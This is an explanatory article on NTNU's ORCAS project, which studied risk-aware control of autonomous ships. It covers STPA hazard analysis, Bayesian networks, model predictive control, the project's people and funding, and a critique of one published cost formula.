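# The ORCAS project: Ingrid Bouwer Utne and online risk control for autonomous ships

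## What ORCAS set out to do, and who took part

ORCAS (Online Risk management and risk Control for Autonomous Ships) was a research project at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) in Trondheim. It ran from 2018 to 2024 under Ingrid Bouwer Utne, a professor of marine safety and risk. An autonomous ship's control system makes some or all navigation decisions itself, with or without people on board or ashore. Utne's group wanted to give this system a running estimate of the ship's risk that would influence speed, machinery and route.

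On an ordinary ship the crew does most of this. The control system raises fairly simple alarms, and the officers on the bridge combine them with the weather, the traffic and what they know about the ship. With no crew aboard, the control system has to detect from its own data that a situation is becoming dangerous, early enough for a change of speed or course to help. Shutting down and restarting a voyage because of faults in the autonomous systems is neither economically viable nor acceptable from a risk perspective, according to NTNU's *ORCAS* page. The Research Council of Norway, which partly funded the project, counts false alarms among those faults. In its project entry, the Council also warns that advanced control systems bring new kinds of failure, caused by interlocks that nobody foresaw at the design stage.

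### Levels of autonomy and layers of control

How much of the crew's judgement the software has to replace depends on the level of autonomy. Utne (2017), in *NTNU Centre for Autonomous Marine Operations and Systems*, a set of slides from the year before ORCAS began, distinguished four levels:

- Level 1, automatic operation: a person directs all functions, some of them preprogrammed. Remotely operated underwater vehicles work this way.
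- Level 2, management by consent: the system recommends actions and turns to the operator at important points for information or a decision.
- Level 3, management by exception: the system acts alone where events move too fast for a person, and the operator can override it within set time limits.
- Level 4, highly autonomous operation: the system plans and replans in unstructured surroundings, and the operator may only receive progress reports.

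A single ship can mix these. Dynamic positioning, in which a computer runs the thrusters to hold a vessel in place, already sits at level 2 or 3 on ships with a full crew, and the level may change between departure, transit and docking. Utne, Rokseth and colleagues (2020), in *Towards supervisory risk control of autonomous ships*, give an example for route planning. If the guidance system merely relays a shore operator's commands, the ship is at level 1. If the operator only names a destination, it is at level 4, or at level 3 where the operator must approve the route. (By the 2017 definitions, waiting for approval looks more like level 2, so the numbers are rough labels.)

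Utne suggests in her slides that higher levels of autonomy may make human misjudgement less frequent, but that operators may also grow complacent and miss the early signs of a serious deviation.

The control software has three layers. The mission layer at the top sets the objective of the voyage and changes the plan when necessary. Below it, the guidance layer turns the plan into waypoints and reference commands. The execution layer at the bottom drives the actuators, such as thrusters and rudders. Utne and colleagues say risk matters in all three, but they put their addition in the mission layer, where the system makes deliberate choices. This separates their idea from fault-tolerant control, an older field that mainly limits the consequences of internal faults and diagnoses them in the execution layer.

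Either the human operator and the surrounding organisation control the risk, or the autonomous system does, a distinction that goes back to *Risk management of autonomous marine systems and operations* (Utne, Sørensen and Schjølberg, 2017). ORCAS was about the second mode, which Utne calls supervisory risk control. In this mode, the control system assesses risk during operation and changes its high-level decisions accordingly. People control the risk at low levels of autonomy and software does at high levels, and one ship may switch between the two during a voyage.

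### Why ordinary risk analysis was not enough

Utne's 2017 slides use a standard definition of risk as a set of triples $\{e_i, p_i, c_i\}$, where each undesired event $e_i$ has a probability $p_i$ and consequences $c_i$. Industry mostly lists these triples while designing a system, and often states the result as an average over time. Utne and colleagues cite an International Maritime Organization proposal for new ships that would limit the yearly risk of death to 1 in 10,000 for crew and 1 in 100,000 for passengers and outsiders. Such figures do little to help a control system choose a speed for the next ten minutes in fog. An online risk model would be more useful because it updates the probabilities during the voyage from sensor readings and other data.

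Ships with dynamic positioning already have a crude form of online risk control. Their software continually calculates whether the vessel could hold its position after any single failure in the thrusters or the power system, and warns the operator if it could not. Utne and colleagues call this a "premature" example of online risk control. The software assumes static conditions, contains no risk model, and only advises the operator.

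ORCAS combined three existing methods. One of them, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), is a hazard analysis that identifies unsafe control actions and the situations that produce them. It treats an accident as a failure of control, which suits software-heavy ships better than checking each component for ways it could break. For example, duplicate machinery in separate rooms offers little protection against a fault in software that controls both sets.

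A Bayesian belief network (BBN) is a graph of causes and effects with probability tables. It uses sensor readings to calculate the likelihood of a hazard. The framework takes the network's nodes and links from the STPA results.

The third method, model predictive control (MPC), repeatedly simulates the near future, picks the sequence of actions that best meets its objective, carries out the first action and plans again. If the objective includes risk as well as fuel and delay, the controller can weigh them against each other. A controller that minimised risk alone would keep the ship in port, because any voyage carries some risk.

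### Money, dates and people

ORCAS was project 280655 at the Research Council of Norway. It was formally a "knowledge-building project for industry" under the council's maritime programme, MAROFF. Kongsberg Maritime, which makes ship control systems, and DNV, a classification society, shared the funding. A classification society sets technical standards for ships and checks vessels against them.

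Sources give different dates for ORCAS. NTNU's project page gives 2018–2024 at the top and 2018–2023 under funding. An early project list from NTNU AMOS, the university's research centre for autonomous marine operations, gives 2018–2021. The longest period, 2018–2024, is the best supported, because it appears in Utne's *Curriculum Vitae* of October 2024 and the last of the project's doctoral candidates finished that year. The earlier end dates probably reflect plans that were later delayed.

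NTNU's project page doesn't include a budget, final report or list of work packages. The project funded three doctoral candidates and one postdoctoral researcher, and the list of these posts is the clearest public description of how the team divided the work. The thesis titles below come from NTNU's *Ingrid Bouwer Utne* page and from press coverage.

| Researcher | Post | Main supervisor | Subject |
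|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas Johansen | Doctoral candidate | Ingrid Bouwer Utne | *Risk-based control of autonomous surface ships* (2024) |
| Tobias Torben | Doctoral candidate | Asgeir J. Sørensen | *Formal approaches to design and verification of safe control systems for autonomous vessels* (2023) |
| Simon Blindheim | Doctoral candidate | Tor Arne Johansen | *Risk-aware decision-making and control of autonomous ships* (2023) |
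| Børge Rokseth | Postdoc, 2018–2020 | Ingrid Bouwer Utne | Risk assessment and control of autonomous ships |

(Thomas Johansen, the doctoral candidate, and Tor Arne Johansen, the professor, are different people, and both names recur in the project's papers.)

The supervision was deliberately interdisciplinary. Utne comes from risk analysis, while Sørensen and Tor Arne Johansen work on control systems, and each of the three co-supervised the others' candidates. Rokseth had just finished a doctorate under Utne on the safety and verification of advanced ships, and had already applied STPA to dynamic positioning. Torben's subject was formal verification, which means checking a system against requirements written in mathematical logic. *Development and testing of a risk-based control system for autonomous ships* (Johansen, Blindheim and colleagues, 2023) combined these lines of work, and all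 three candidates wrote it with all three supervisors.

The companies' contacts were Sverre Torben at Kongsberg Maritime and Jon Arne Glomsrud at DNV. Glomsrud also co-authored two of Tobias Torben's journal articles on testing and verification, so DNV contributed more than funding.

### Utne's case for risk-aware ships

Before becoming an academic, Utne trained as an officer in the Norwegian navy in 1995–1997, then worked as an operations officer on two frigates, KNM Narvik and KNM Stavanger, including three months with a NATO force in the Atlantic. Utne completed a doctorate in safety, reliability and maintenance in 2007 and became a full professor in 2011. While visiting the University of California, Berkeley, in 2010, Utne joined the Deepwater Horizon Study Group, which advised US authorities on the blowout in the Gulf of Mexico. From 2020 to 2022 Utne sat on a government committee on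 cruise-ship safety, set up after the Viking Sky nearly ran aground in a storm in 2019 with almost 1,400 people on board.

In June 2024 Utne made the argument to a general audience in *Autonomous vessels need to be more afraid of dying*, published in Norwegian SciTech News. NTNU co-publishes the magazine and lists Utne as a co-author of the piece, so it is best read as advocacy.

Utne said that developers often spend a long time on control systems and algorithms and bring in risk analysis late. ORCAS started from the risk models and built the algorithms on them. Utne was "not aware of any others who are working in this way". The 2020 framework paper makes the narrower, more easily checked claim that earlier work lacked a systematic hazard analysis that feeds a risk model inside the ship's own controller. Other researchers had already built Bayesian networks that update as new information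 arrives, and a 2016 method for collision avoidance already used MPC.

Utne also objected to using the distance between vessels as a measure of risk. Engineers in control and artificial intelligence commonly do this, but it leaves out grounding, fire, capsizing and sinking. Utne proposed risk models that use several factors, including the weather forecast, to determine whether a vessel should speed up or slow down. The objection is fair within limits, but distance still matters in the project's own work. In the 2020 paper's case study, the hazard is that the ship fails to keep a safe distance from obstacles. The difference is that the estimated likelihood of this failure depends on traffic density, visibility, sensor reliability and how well the ship can manoeuvre.

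The interview's main example is the loss of the frigate KNM Helge Ingstad. Shortly after four in the morning on 8 November 2018, the 133-metre warship was heading south through the Hjeltefjord, northwest of Bergen, with 137 people on board. It was not sending the automatic identification signal that lets other ships track a vessel, although it showed on their radar. It collided with the TS Sola, a 250-metre tanker loaded with crude oil. The tanker tore a hole almost 50 metres long in the frigate's side. Seven people were injured and nobody died.

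The tanker had radioed the frigate to ask for a change of course, but the frigate's officer of the watch did not understand that the tanker was moving. Neither that officer nor the one going off duty had recognised it as a tanker. Ashore, the operator at the Fedje vessel traffic centre had forgotten to plot the frigate's course when the ship entered the area. In its first report, the Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority found the centre's automatic plotting and warning functions inadequate.

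Utne thought that artificial intelligence could have given both the bridge and the traffic centre a better understanding of the situation, provided that people found the systems usable and actually used them. Nobody has tested this judgement by replaying the collision with such a system in place. Utne did not consider AI and autonomous systems an adequate safeguard on their own. The example fits ORCAS only in part, because Helge Ingstad had a full crew. The help Utne describes is decision support for people, which belongs to the first mode of risk control and is easier to build and trust than a ship that acts on its own risk estimate.

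### UNLOCK, and what came after

Utne ran a sister project, UNLOCK, over nearly the same years, and accounts tend to mix the two up. According to NTNU's *UNLOCK* page, the project studied supervisory risk control for underwater robots and flying drones, with case studies in ocean mapping and industrial inspection. ORCAS dealt with ships and had industrial partners, while UNLOCK was funded by FRINATEK, a Research Council scheme for basic science, and had its own project number (274441) and researchers. Utne, Sørensen and Tor Arne Johansen were the principal scientists on UNLOCK too, and the 2020 framework paper credits both projects. Some results are hard to assign to one or the other. When Utne told the magazine about experiments on Grethe, an unmanned surface vessel owned by NTNU, she was talking about both projects together.

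The largest follow-up project is BREACH. The European Research Council awarded Utne an Advanced Grant of NOK 29 million for it in 2024, according to Norwegian SciTech News' *NOK 29 million to make robots smarter* (2024). The Maritime Executive's *EU Funds Project to Help Autonomous Systems Handle Imminent Danger* put the sum at $2.6 million. BREACH addresses both modes of risk control, in that the machine should assess risk and the human supervisor should be able to see that assessment in time to intervene.

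In the European Union's CORDIS entry for the grant, *A human-like perception system for marine applications*, Utne writes that there are "a few preliminary concepts" for coupling risk models with control algorithms, but no fundamental framework for risk-based control and decision support. Grant applicants have reason to stress what is missing, but Utne applied under a 2023 call, when ORCAS had been running for about five years, and did not present the problem as solved.

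BREACH is at an early stage. The 2024 announcement described a five-year project, but NTNU's *ERC Advanced Grant BREACH* page lists a period of just over four years, from 1 December 2025 to the end of 2029. By late 2026 the project had filled its four doctoral and two postdoctoral posts. The doctoral topics include risk monitoring and visualisation, human–system interaction, and supervisory risk control with verification. Rokseth, now an associate professor of engineering cybernetics at NTNU, co-supervises the verification work. The project page lists aims and staff but no results so far.

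Related research continues at SFI AutoShip, a Norwegian research centre for autonomous ships that runs until 2028, where Utne leads the work on safety and assurance. According to the centre's *News & Events* page, two of Utne's doctoral students there graduated in 2026. Both went to companies that had funded ORCAS. Spencer Dugan, whose thesis was about ships that lose power and drift aground, joined DNV. Susanna Dybwad Kristensen defended a thesis in September on online risk modelling of autonomous surface vessels and moved to Kongsberg Maritime.

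## Turning a hazard analysis into a risk model that updates at sea

Risk analysts have to decide which causes go into a Bayesian belief network and how they connect before it can calculate anything. They had no settled method for this and usually relied on their own knowledge of the system or worked backwards from accident reports. The 2020 framework paper by Utne and colleagues proposes a fixed procedure. Four steps of hazard analysis (S1 to S4) supply the nodes and links, and five more steps (B1 to B5) turn them into a network that runs during the voyage.

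### Why the procedure starts with STPA

Accident reports are a good source of probabilities when there are enough accidents. *Dynamic risk modelling of maritime accidents based on HFACS-PV and Bayesian Networks* takes its probabilities from reports on accidents in the Dover Strait between 2004 and 2020, supplemented with expert judgement, but autonomous ships have no comparable record.

In *Assessing Ship Risk Model Applicability to Marine Autonomous Surface Ships*, Thieme, Utne and Haugen scored 64 collision and grounding risk models for conventional ships against nine criteria, including software performance, communication and the interface between operator and machine. Ten models met six or more of the criteria, but none was suitable for direct use on an autonomous ship.

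In STPA, a method the safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed, the analyst draws the system as a hierarchy of controllers and asks how each command could lead to harm. The analysis does not require records of past accidents.

The method identifies causes but not their probabilities, and it can't rank control actions by importance. Utne and colleagues therefore had no rule for when to stop adding detail and left that decision to the analyst.

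### The hazard analysis, step by step

The paper's example is an unmanned ship that follows a planned route while a supervisor ashore monitors it. The ship may change the route on its own to avoid obstacles or bad weather.

Step S1 takes a description of the ship and produces a diagram of who controls what. The remote operator, who is above the guidance and execution layers, plans the voyage and can order a fallback, such as holding position. The case study follows only one of the guidance system's four responsibilities, updating the route from real-time data.

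The researchers then brainstormed what information this task requires and identified eight "process variables". Four describe an obstacle's intentions, signals, type and motion. The other four are whether an obstacle lies on the route, the ship's own motion, its planned route and the minimum safe distance. If the guidance system has the wrong value for any of these, it can produce a dangerous route even when its calculation is sensible.

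Step S2 defines the accident as a collision with an obstacle, and the hazard that precedes it as a failure to keep a safe distance. The safety constraint that follows from this hazard is that the ship must keep a zone around itself free of obstacles. Obstacles include shallow water, so the example also covers some groundings.

Step S3 combines the responsibility with the constraint to find unsafe control actions. A command can be unsafe because the controller gives it, withholds it, mistimes it or applies it for the wrong duration. Duration doesn't matter here, since a route update is a single event. The other possibilities yield four unsafe control actions:

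- The new route would bring an obstacle inside the safety zone.
- The new route is safe, but the ship fails to follow it.
- The guidance system provides no update when the ship needs one.
- The update comes too late.

The rest of the case study concerns the first of these. In step S4, the analysts identified seven scenarios in which it could come about and listed causes for each. They went through the control diagram looking for anything that could push the system out of its normal state, such as worn equipment, rough weather or confusing signals from another vessel. Leveson's handbook advises against adding a separate analysis of component failures at this point, but Rokseth, Utne and Vinnem had found the combination useful in earlier work on dynamic positioning.

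### How scenarios become nodes

Step B1 keeps the top of the network unchanged. The hazard, failure to keep a safe distance, becomes the end node, and the unsafe route update becomes the node that feeds into it.

In step B2, the analyst turns each scenario into a high-level risk influencing factor, a condition that raises or lowers the risk. For example, the scenario "an obstacle behaves unexpectedly" becomes the factor "prediction of obstacle intention", which can be correct, imprecise or incorrect. In step B3, the analyst connects the causes of each scenario to its factor as input nodes.

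| Scenario | High-level factor | Input nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. An obstacle behaves unexpectedly | Prediction of obstacle intention | Obstacle's type, signalling, technical condition and manoeuvrability; traffic density; type of traffic situation |
| 2. The ship's estimate of its own position or motion is wrong | Estimation of own navigational states | Reliability of the estimate; weather |
| 3. The estimate of an obstacle's position or motion is wrong | Estimation of obstacle's navigational states | Reliability of tracking; weather; visibility |
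| 4. The system misclassifies an obstacle | Obstacle classification | Reliability of classification; visibility; obstacle type |
| 5. The system misses one of several obstacles | Obstacle detection time | Reliability of detection; traffic density; speed of own ship; speed of obstacle |
| 6. Every available route enters the safety zone | Feasible navigational options | Traffic density; narrowness of the waterway; own manoeuvrability; weather |
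| 7. The ship can't turn sharply enough to follow the new route | Trajectory-following performance | Speed of own ship; own manoeuvrability; minimum turn radius; weather |

Several causes appear more than once in the right-hand column. Traffic density affects three factors and weather affects four, but each is a single node with several outgoing links, so the column's 26 entries reduce to 17 input nodes. Sharing nodes allows the calculation to include the way one change in the weather worsens several factors together, which would be lost if the factors were treated as independent.

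The analyst first links all seven factors to the unsafe update, then checks whether any of them acts through another. Misclassification leads to an unsafe update only through the prediction of intentions. If the system labels an iceberg as a cargo ship, the guidance system predicts that the iceberg will give way and plans an unsafe route on that basis. The analyst therefore links classification to the prediction of intentions, and that prediction to the unsafe update. Errors in estimating an obstacle's motion also act through the prediction of intentions.

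This is the analyst's judgement, and it is open to question. The paper lists the minimum safe distance among the variables relevant to the misclassification scenario, but the network has no link from a wrong label to the size of the safety zone. If the required distance depends on the type of obstacle, a wrong label could also make the zone too small, even when the ship predicts the obstacle's movements correctly.

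### States, tables and the cost of detail

Step B4 gives every node a set of possible states and every child node a conditional probability table. The table lists the probability of each child state for every combination of the parents' states. The hazard analysis helps define the states but provides no numbers for the tables. Utne and colleagues also took some states, such as low, medium and high traffic density, from collision studies of conventional ships.

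This step is less mechanical than the earlier ones. In the hazard analysis, "type of traffic situation" distinguished disorganised traffic from an orderly one-way flow, but its listed states are overtaking, crossing and head-on, which describe a different property. The weather node can be good, storm, rain, windy or fog, but only one at a time, although rain and wind often occur together. According to the paper, the states need further validation once someone collects data for the tables.

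The size of the tables is a bigger difficulty. The six inputs to "prediction of obstacle intention" are obstacle type (6 states), traffic density (3), traffic situation (3), signalling (2), technical condition (3) and manoeuvrability (3). A full table needs a row for every combination:

$$6 \times 3 \times 3 \times 2 \times 3 \times 3 = 972$$

The factor also has two parents from step B2, obstacle classification and the estimate of the obstacle's motion, with three states each. They raise the count to $972 \times 9 = 8{,}748$ rows. Each row holds three probabilities that must add up to one, so two have to be chosen per row. That makes 17,496 numbers for a single node, too many for any group of experts to estimate one by one.

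The paper describes the obstacle's manoeuvrability as a result of its type and technical condition. If the model linked those two to the prediction only through manoeuvrability, the table would shrink from 8,748 rows to 486, plus a separate 18-row table for manoeuvrability. However, the model could then no longer account for other effects of obstacle type, such as pleasure boats behaving less predictably than equally manoeuvrable cargo ships.

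### Updating the network during the voyage

In step B5, the analyst makes the model an online one by deciding which nodes sensors can measure, which depend on historical data or expert judgement, and how often to update each one. Traffic density, for example, needs frequent updates. The reliability of the ship's position estimate could be a fixed value based on the quality of the equipment, or the software could monitor the noise in each sensor and react when the satellite signal drops out. Monitoring is more informative but requires more computation.

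A small calculation shows what an update does. All the probabilities here are invented for illustration, as is the sensor reading. Suppose the ship misclassifies 5% of obstacles. Its camera and radar disagree about 60% of the obstacles it misclassifies and 10% of those it classifies correctly. The two sensors now disagree about an object ahead. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the classification is wrong becomes

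$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{disagree}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.05}{0.6 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.95} = \frac{0.03}{0.125} = 0.24$$

The change then passes along the links. Suppose the system predicts an obstacle's intentions incorrectly half the time after a wrong classification and 5% of the time after a correct one. The probability of an incorrect prediction rises from 7.25% to 15.8%:

$$0.24 \times 0.5 + 0.76 \times 0.05 = 0.158$$

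If an incorrect prediction leads to an unsafe route update 20% of the time, and any other prediction does so 1% of the time, the probability of an unsafe update rises from about 2.4% to 4.0%. The estimate has risen by two thirds before anything has happened to the ship, early enough for a controller to slow it down or choose a wider route.

### Where the probabilities come from

The 2020 paper contains no such numbers of its own. Utne and colleagues left the probability tables out of scope and pointed to standard methods for filling them. They ran no sensitivity analysis or validation because their main purpose was to demonstrate the link between STPA and the network. Citing limited space, they followed only one responsibility of the guidance system, and the finished network covers one of the four unsafe control actions they had found for it. A model of the whole hazard would need a network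 for each unsafe control action, merged into one without counting shared causes twice, and they left this to later work. The case study demonstrates a traceable way to draw the graph, but it can't show that the graph gives useful estimates.

Later ORCAS work had to fill in the network's probabilities, because a controller can't use the network without them. In *Supervisory Risk Control of Autonomous Surface Ships*, Johansen and Utne (2022) connected an STPA-based network to a controller that weighs risk against operating cost, and Johansen and colleagues built on this in 2023. According to their abstracts, both papers base the method on STPA, but neither abstract gives a source for the probabilities. The 2023 network also included nodes for the severity of an accident's consequences, which the 2020 example had left out.

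*Risk-Informed Path Planning* (Gezer, Kaya and colleagues, 2026), a newer paper from Utne's circle, explains how it sets the probabilities in its network for collision and grounding. BREACH, SFI AutoShip and other sources outside ORCAS funded the work. The paper uses "ranked nodes", a technique in which the analyst gives each parent node a weight for how strongly it raises or lowers the child node, and adds a variance for the uncertainty. A formula then generates the child's probability table. For the 2020 paper's "prediction of obstacle intention" node, eight weights and a variance could replace the 17,496 probabilities, provided someone first arranged unordered states, such as obstacle types, on a scale.

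This makes the work manageable but doesn't make the numbers more accurate. Gezer and colleagues set the weights themselves and did not calibrate the network to accident data. They say its probabilities are for comparing situations and are not accident frequencies. Such a model can support the judgement that one route is riskier than another, but it can't establish that a ship meets a yearly limit on the risk of death. Gezer and colleagues suggest the Delphi method, a structured way of collecting expert judgements, as a next step.

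Traffic data could replace some of the guesswork. Celik et al. (2026), in *Integrating geometric and causation probability approaches into DBN*, updated the probabilities in a collision model in real time using the identification signals that ships broadcast. These signals could inform nodes such as traffic density and obstacle speed, but not how often a particular ship's software misclassifies what its camera sees. Measuring that would require testing the software.

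### Checking whether the model is right

Weak validation is common across the field. *Validation of Human Centred Bayesian Networks* (Tecklenburg and Sill Torres, 2025) cites a review of 115 journal papers from 2000 to 2022 that applied Bayesian networks to shipping. Only 76 included any validation, and for 55 of those it was a sensitivity analysis, which changes the probabilities slightly and records how much the result moves. This identifies the inputs worth measuring carefully, but a network that is missing a cause can still pass.

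Tecklenburg and Sill Torres, who work at the German Aerospace Center, tried several checks on their own network, which models a ship's anchor cutting a wind farm's export cable. The most productive was a walkthrough with experts. In the original scenario, a drifting ship dropped its anchor on purpose. A former captain told them this was unrealistic, an error that adjusting probabilities would not have revealed, and they changed the scenario to an unsecured anchor running out by accident.

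They also compared the network with a real event, the damage that the container ship NewNew Polar Bear caused in the Baltic Sea in October 2023. When they entered the known circumstances, the probability of a cut cable was about 55%, whereas in the baseline the cable was 99% likely to be intact. Those circumstances included the anchor hitting the cable, which makes the test weaker than it looks.

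Experts can also disagree, and a single set of weights does not show this. *A holistic approach to risk assessment for maritime autonomous ship operations* (2026), a doctoral thesis at Istanbul Technical University, treats disagreement as part of the result and tests whether its conclusions hold when the assumptions change.

Most of these checks would suit the 2020 network. Experienced navigators could review its seven scenarios for missing links, such as the one from misclassification to the size of the safety zone. Once the tables are filled in, an analyst could set visibility to low and traffic density to high, then check that the probability of the hazard rises. Comparing the network with past accidents would be harder because the accident reports describe ships with crews, so they offer no evidence on factors such as the reliability of automatic obstacle classification.

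## Letting estimated risk choose speed, machinery and route

ORCAS produced two main designs for a controller that acts on risk. Thomas Johansen and Utne put a Bayesian network on board and let a supervisory risk controller (SRC) choose the ship's settings. Simon Blindheim, working with Tor Arne Johansen and Utne, wrote the results of a hazard analysis directly into the cost function of a route planner, so no separate risk model runs during the voyage. Blindheim later extended the planner to cover machinery, and that version does run a risk model on board.

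### Choosing settings with a Bayesian network

The SRC that Johansen and Utne built can change the ship's active machinery system, control mode and target speed. In their case study, it chose the best combination of these settings along a route as conditions changed.

The SRC weighs risk against operating cost, so both must be in the same unit. The simplest rule is to multiply the probability of an accident by its cost, add the operating cost and pick the setting with the lowest total. The table applies this rule to one stretch of a route, using invented figures in kroner and assuming an accident would cost NOK 50 million.

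| Conditions | Speed | Accident probability | Expected accident cost | Fuel and delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Full | 1 in 100,000 | 500 | 3,000 | **3,500** |
| Clear | Half | 1 in 200,000 | 250 | 4,000 | 4,250 |
| Fog | Full | 1 in 10,000 | 5,000 | 3,000 | 8,000 |
| Fog | Half | 1 in 40,000 | 1,250 | 4,000 | **5,250** |

The ship keeps full speed in clear weather and slows down in fog. If an accident were assumed to cost only NOK 10 million, full speed would cost less in fog too, at NOK 4,000 compared with NOK 4,250 for the slower speed, so whoever sets the accident cost also determines how cautious the ship is.

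Errors in the probabilities have the same effect as errors in the accident's cost. Dividing every probability by five changes the decision exactly as lowering that cost did. This is a problem for networks like the one Gezer and colleagues built, whose probabilities are good for comparing situations but are not accident frequencies. Such a network can correctly rank fog as more dangerous than clear weather and still make the ship slow down too often or too rarely.

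Johansen and Utne followed this work with a 2024 paper, *Human–autonomy collaboration in supervisory risk control of autonomous ships*, in the same year as Johansen's thesis. A Bayesian network has an advantage if an operator ashore shares the decisions, because the operator can look up which node raised the risk estimate.

### From a safety constraint to a cost

For *Risk-based supervisory control for autonomous ship navigation* (2023), Blindheim, Johansen and Utne first carried out an STPA in workshops with industry participants in spring 2019. The analysis covered groundings and collisions with fixed, mapped obstacles, and produced five safety constraints written in ordinary sentences.

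The researchers searched each sentence for nouns naming something a computer could measure, such as "trajectory" and "minimum separation distance". They derived inequalities from two of the five constraints. The other three mostly concern the optimisation itself, such as whether it finishes in time.

The plainest constraint requires the ship to keep a minimum distance from land and shallow water. If $d$ is the distance to the nearest obstacle and $d_{\text{sep}}$ is the minimum separation, the inequality is

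$$d > d_{\text{sep}}$$

The next step defines a slack variable, which is the distance the ship has to spare:

$$s = d - d_{\text{sep}}$$

The last step turns the slack into a cost that grows quickly as the ship runs out of room:

$$\text{cost} = \mu e^{-\zeta s}$$

Here $\mu$ is the cost at the limit and $\zeta$ determines how fast the cost falls with distance. With illustrative values of $\mu = 1$, $\zeta = 0.02$ per metre and a separation limit of 100 metres, the cost is 2.7 at 50 metres, 1 at 100 metres, 0.14 at 200 metres and 0.02 at 300 metres. A small reef close to the ship therefore counts for more than a large island farther away.

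The risk cost has three terms of this form:

- The separation term is the one above.
- The margin term adds a safety distance $d_{\text{safe}}$, so its slack is $d - d_{\text{sep}} - d_{\text{safe}}$. The extra room gives the crew or the control system time to restart the engines after a blackout.
- The wind term multiplies the distance by a wind factor $f$, so its slack is $d \cdot f - d_{\text{sep}}$.

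The researchers weighted the terms using risk priority numbers from reliability engineering. They scored severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiplied the three scores.

| Term | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | 9 | 4 | 3 | 108 |
| Margin | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 |
| Wind | 9 | 6 | 4 | 216 |

The priority numbers are products of rankings, so 216 does not mean twice the risk of 108. Blindheim, Johansen and Utne chose the values for demonstration and used them only as a starting point for setting $\mu$ and $\zeta$. They then adjusted the coefficients by hand over repeated simulations, and acknowledge that this can weaken the link to the priority numbers.

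With the same $\zeta$, the margin term is the separation term multiplied by a constant, $e^{\zeta d_{\text{safe}}}$, apart from its own weight. The researchers noticed that they could get the same behaviour by adjusting the separation term, but they kept the margin term for completeness.

The model predictive controller adds the risk cost to the costs of straying from the planned route, exceeding the reference speed and working the engine and rudder hard. It assigns a high cost to entering the separation zone instead of banning it, because a ban could leave the solver with no permitted route. With a high cost, the solver can still find the least bad route. Blindheim, Johansen and Utne point out that this route could even include running the ship aground on purpose to avoid losing it.

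### The simulations near Giske

The planner needs the location of shallow water. Blindheim had written software to provide this, SeaCharts, which turns an electronic navigational chart (ENC) into polygons that a program can measure distances to. The operator chooses a minimum depth, and everything shallower becomes an obstacle. SeaCharts makes up the first part of Blindheim's thesis, *Risk-aware decision-making and control of autonomous ships* (2023).

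The researchers simulated nine square kilometres of water south of the island of Giske, on Norway's west coast, and counted anything shallower than 10 metres as an obstacle. They simplified each obstacle to its convex hull, the shape of a rubber band stretched around it. The hull is never farther from the ship than the obstacle itself, so the simplification is cautious, but it closes off bays.

The planned route cut slightly into the 50-metre buffer that the researchers had drawn around one island. With the separation term switched on, the simulated ship steered clear of it. With islands on both sides, the ship found a path between them, and the margin term moved this path farther from the shore. Widening the fixed buffer to 200 metres left the ship only a narrow channel, and 400-metre buffers would have closed the strait. A penalty that rises gradually avoids this problem because the ship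 can still pass if the detour would be worse.

Each plan covered the next 20 minutes in 30-second steps. A desktop computer took 6.5 to 12.4 seconds to produce and plot 20 successive plans, or roughly 0.3 to 0.6 seconds per plan. That is fast enough to replan every second, at least for a chart this small.

### A problem with the wind term

The wind factor is the wind speed multiplied by a number between 0 and 1 that measures how directly the wind blows from the ship towards the nearest obstacle. It is zero when the wind blows away from the obstacle. Blindheim, Johansen and Utne write that the risk should rise when wind drives the ship towards land, but the published formula does the opposite. A stronger onshore wind increases $d \cdot f$, which increases the slack and lowers the cost.

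Suppose the ship is 200 metres from shore, with $\mu = 1$, $\zeta = 0.001$ and a separation of 100 metres. The wind term is then 1.11 in calm weather, 0.41 in an onshore wind of 5 metres per second and 0.15 at 10 metres per second.

The simulations still look reasonable because the planner moves the ship in whichever direction lowers the cost, so the route depends on how the cost changes from place to place. In calm weather or an offshore wind, the wind term is the same everywhere and doesn't affect the route. In an onshore wind, the term falls with distance from land, so the planner steers the ship out to sea, as the plots show.

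The strength of the push is wrong, however. For a given distance, it peaks at $f = 1/(\zeta d)$ and then weakens. In the example it is strongest at 5 metres per second, so a gale would move the ship less than a breeze. The level of the cost also matters, because the design compares it with a maximum that operators ashore have set, and the printed formula makes an onshore gale look safer than a calm.

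Requiring a larger separation in an onshore wind would fix this. Reversing the sign of the slack would not, since the cost would then grow as the ship moved away from land. The error may be only in the printed equations, but it affects the term with the highest priority number.

### What the planner left out

The simulations had no other moving vessels, waves or current, and the ship did not have to follow the international collision regulations (COLREGs). Blindheim, Johansen and Utne also left out docking, sensor errors and the consequences of a grounding, such as an oil spill. They argue that these omissions are suitable for a proof of concept and expect the method to handle collision avoidance later.

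That extension is difficult because another ship, unlike a reef, may respond to what the autonomous ship does. The planner would need to predict the other ship's behaviour as well as include another cost term. Blindheim worked on this separately. The thesis includes a 2022 paper, led by Trym Tengesdal, on a planner that considers several scenarios to avoid both collisions and groundings.

The hand tuning is a more basic weakness. The researchers judged the routes by looking at them, arguing that nobody can know the "true" risk and that people disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Both points are fair, but one could still run a stricter test by simulating thousands of engine failures in random weather and counting how often the ship ran aground with and without the risk terms.

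The planner is also not guaranteed to find the best route. The result depends heavily on the initial guess, and if the planner runs out of time, it may return a route that is dangerous or physically impossible. The researchers suggest a backup controller or human intervention for such cases.

All three risk terms measure distance to the nearest obstacle, and one adjusts it for wind. This is close to the practice Utne criticised in her 2024 interview. The hazard analysis helped determine which distances mattered, but it didn't add visibility, sensor reliability or engine condition to the calculation.

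### Planning route and machinery together

Engine condition matters most near land, where a ship that loses power can drift ashore. The ship can lower this risk by staying farther out or by running its machinery in a more reliable mode, but both use more fuel. Rokseth and Utne had already built a controller that chose only the machinery mode, but this choice had a limited effect on fuel use and risk. Blindheim, Rokseth and Johansen therefore planned the route and the machinery together in *Autonomous Machinery Management for Supervisory Risk Control Using Particle Swarm Optimization* (2023).

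This required a different kind of optimiser, because the solver in the earlier planner follows slopes, and there is no slope between one machinery mode and another. Particle swarm optimisation doesn't need slopes. It scatters many candidate solutions at random, then repeatedly moves each one towards the best found so far, with some randomness. It can handle sudden jumps in the cost function but, like the earlier solver, doesn't guarantee the best answer.

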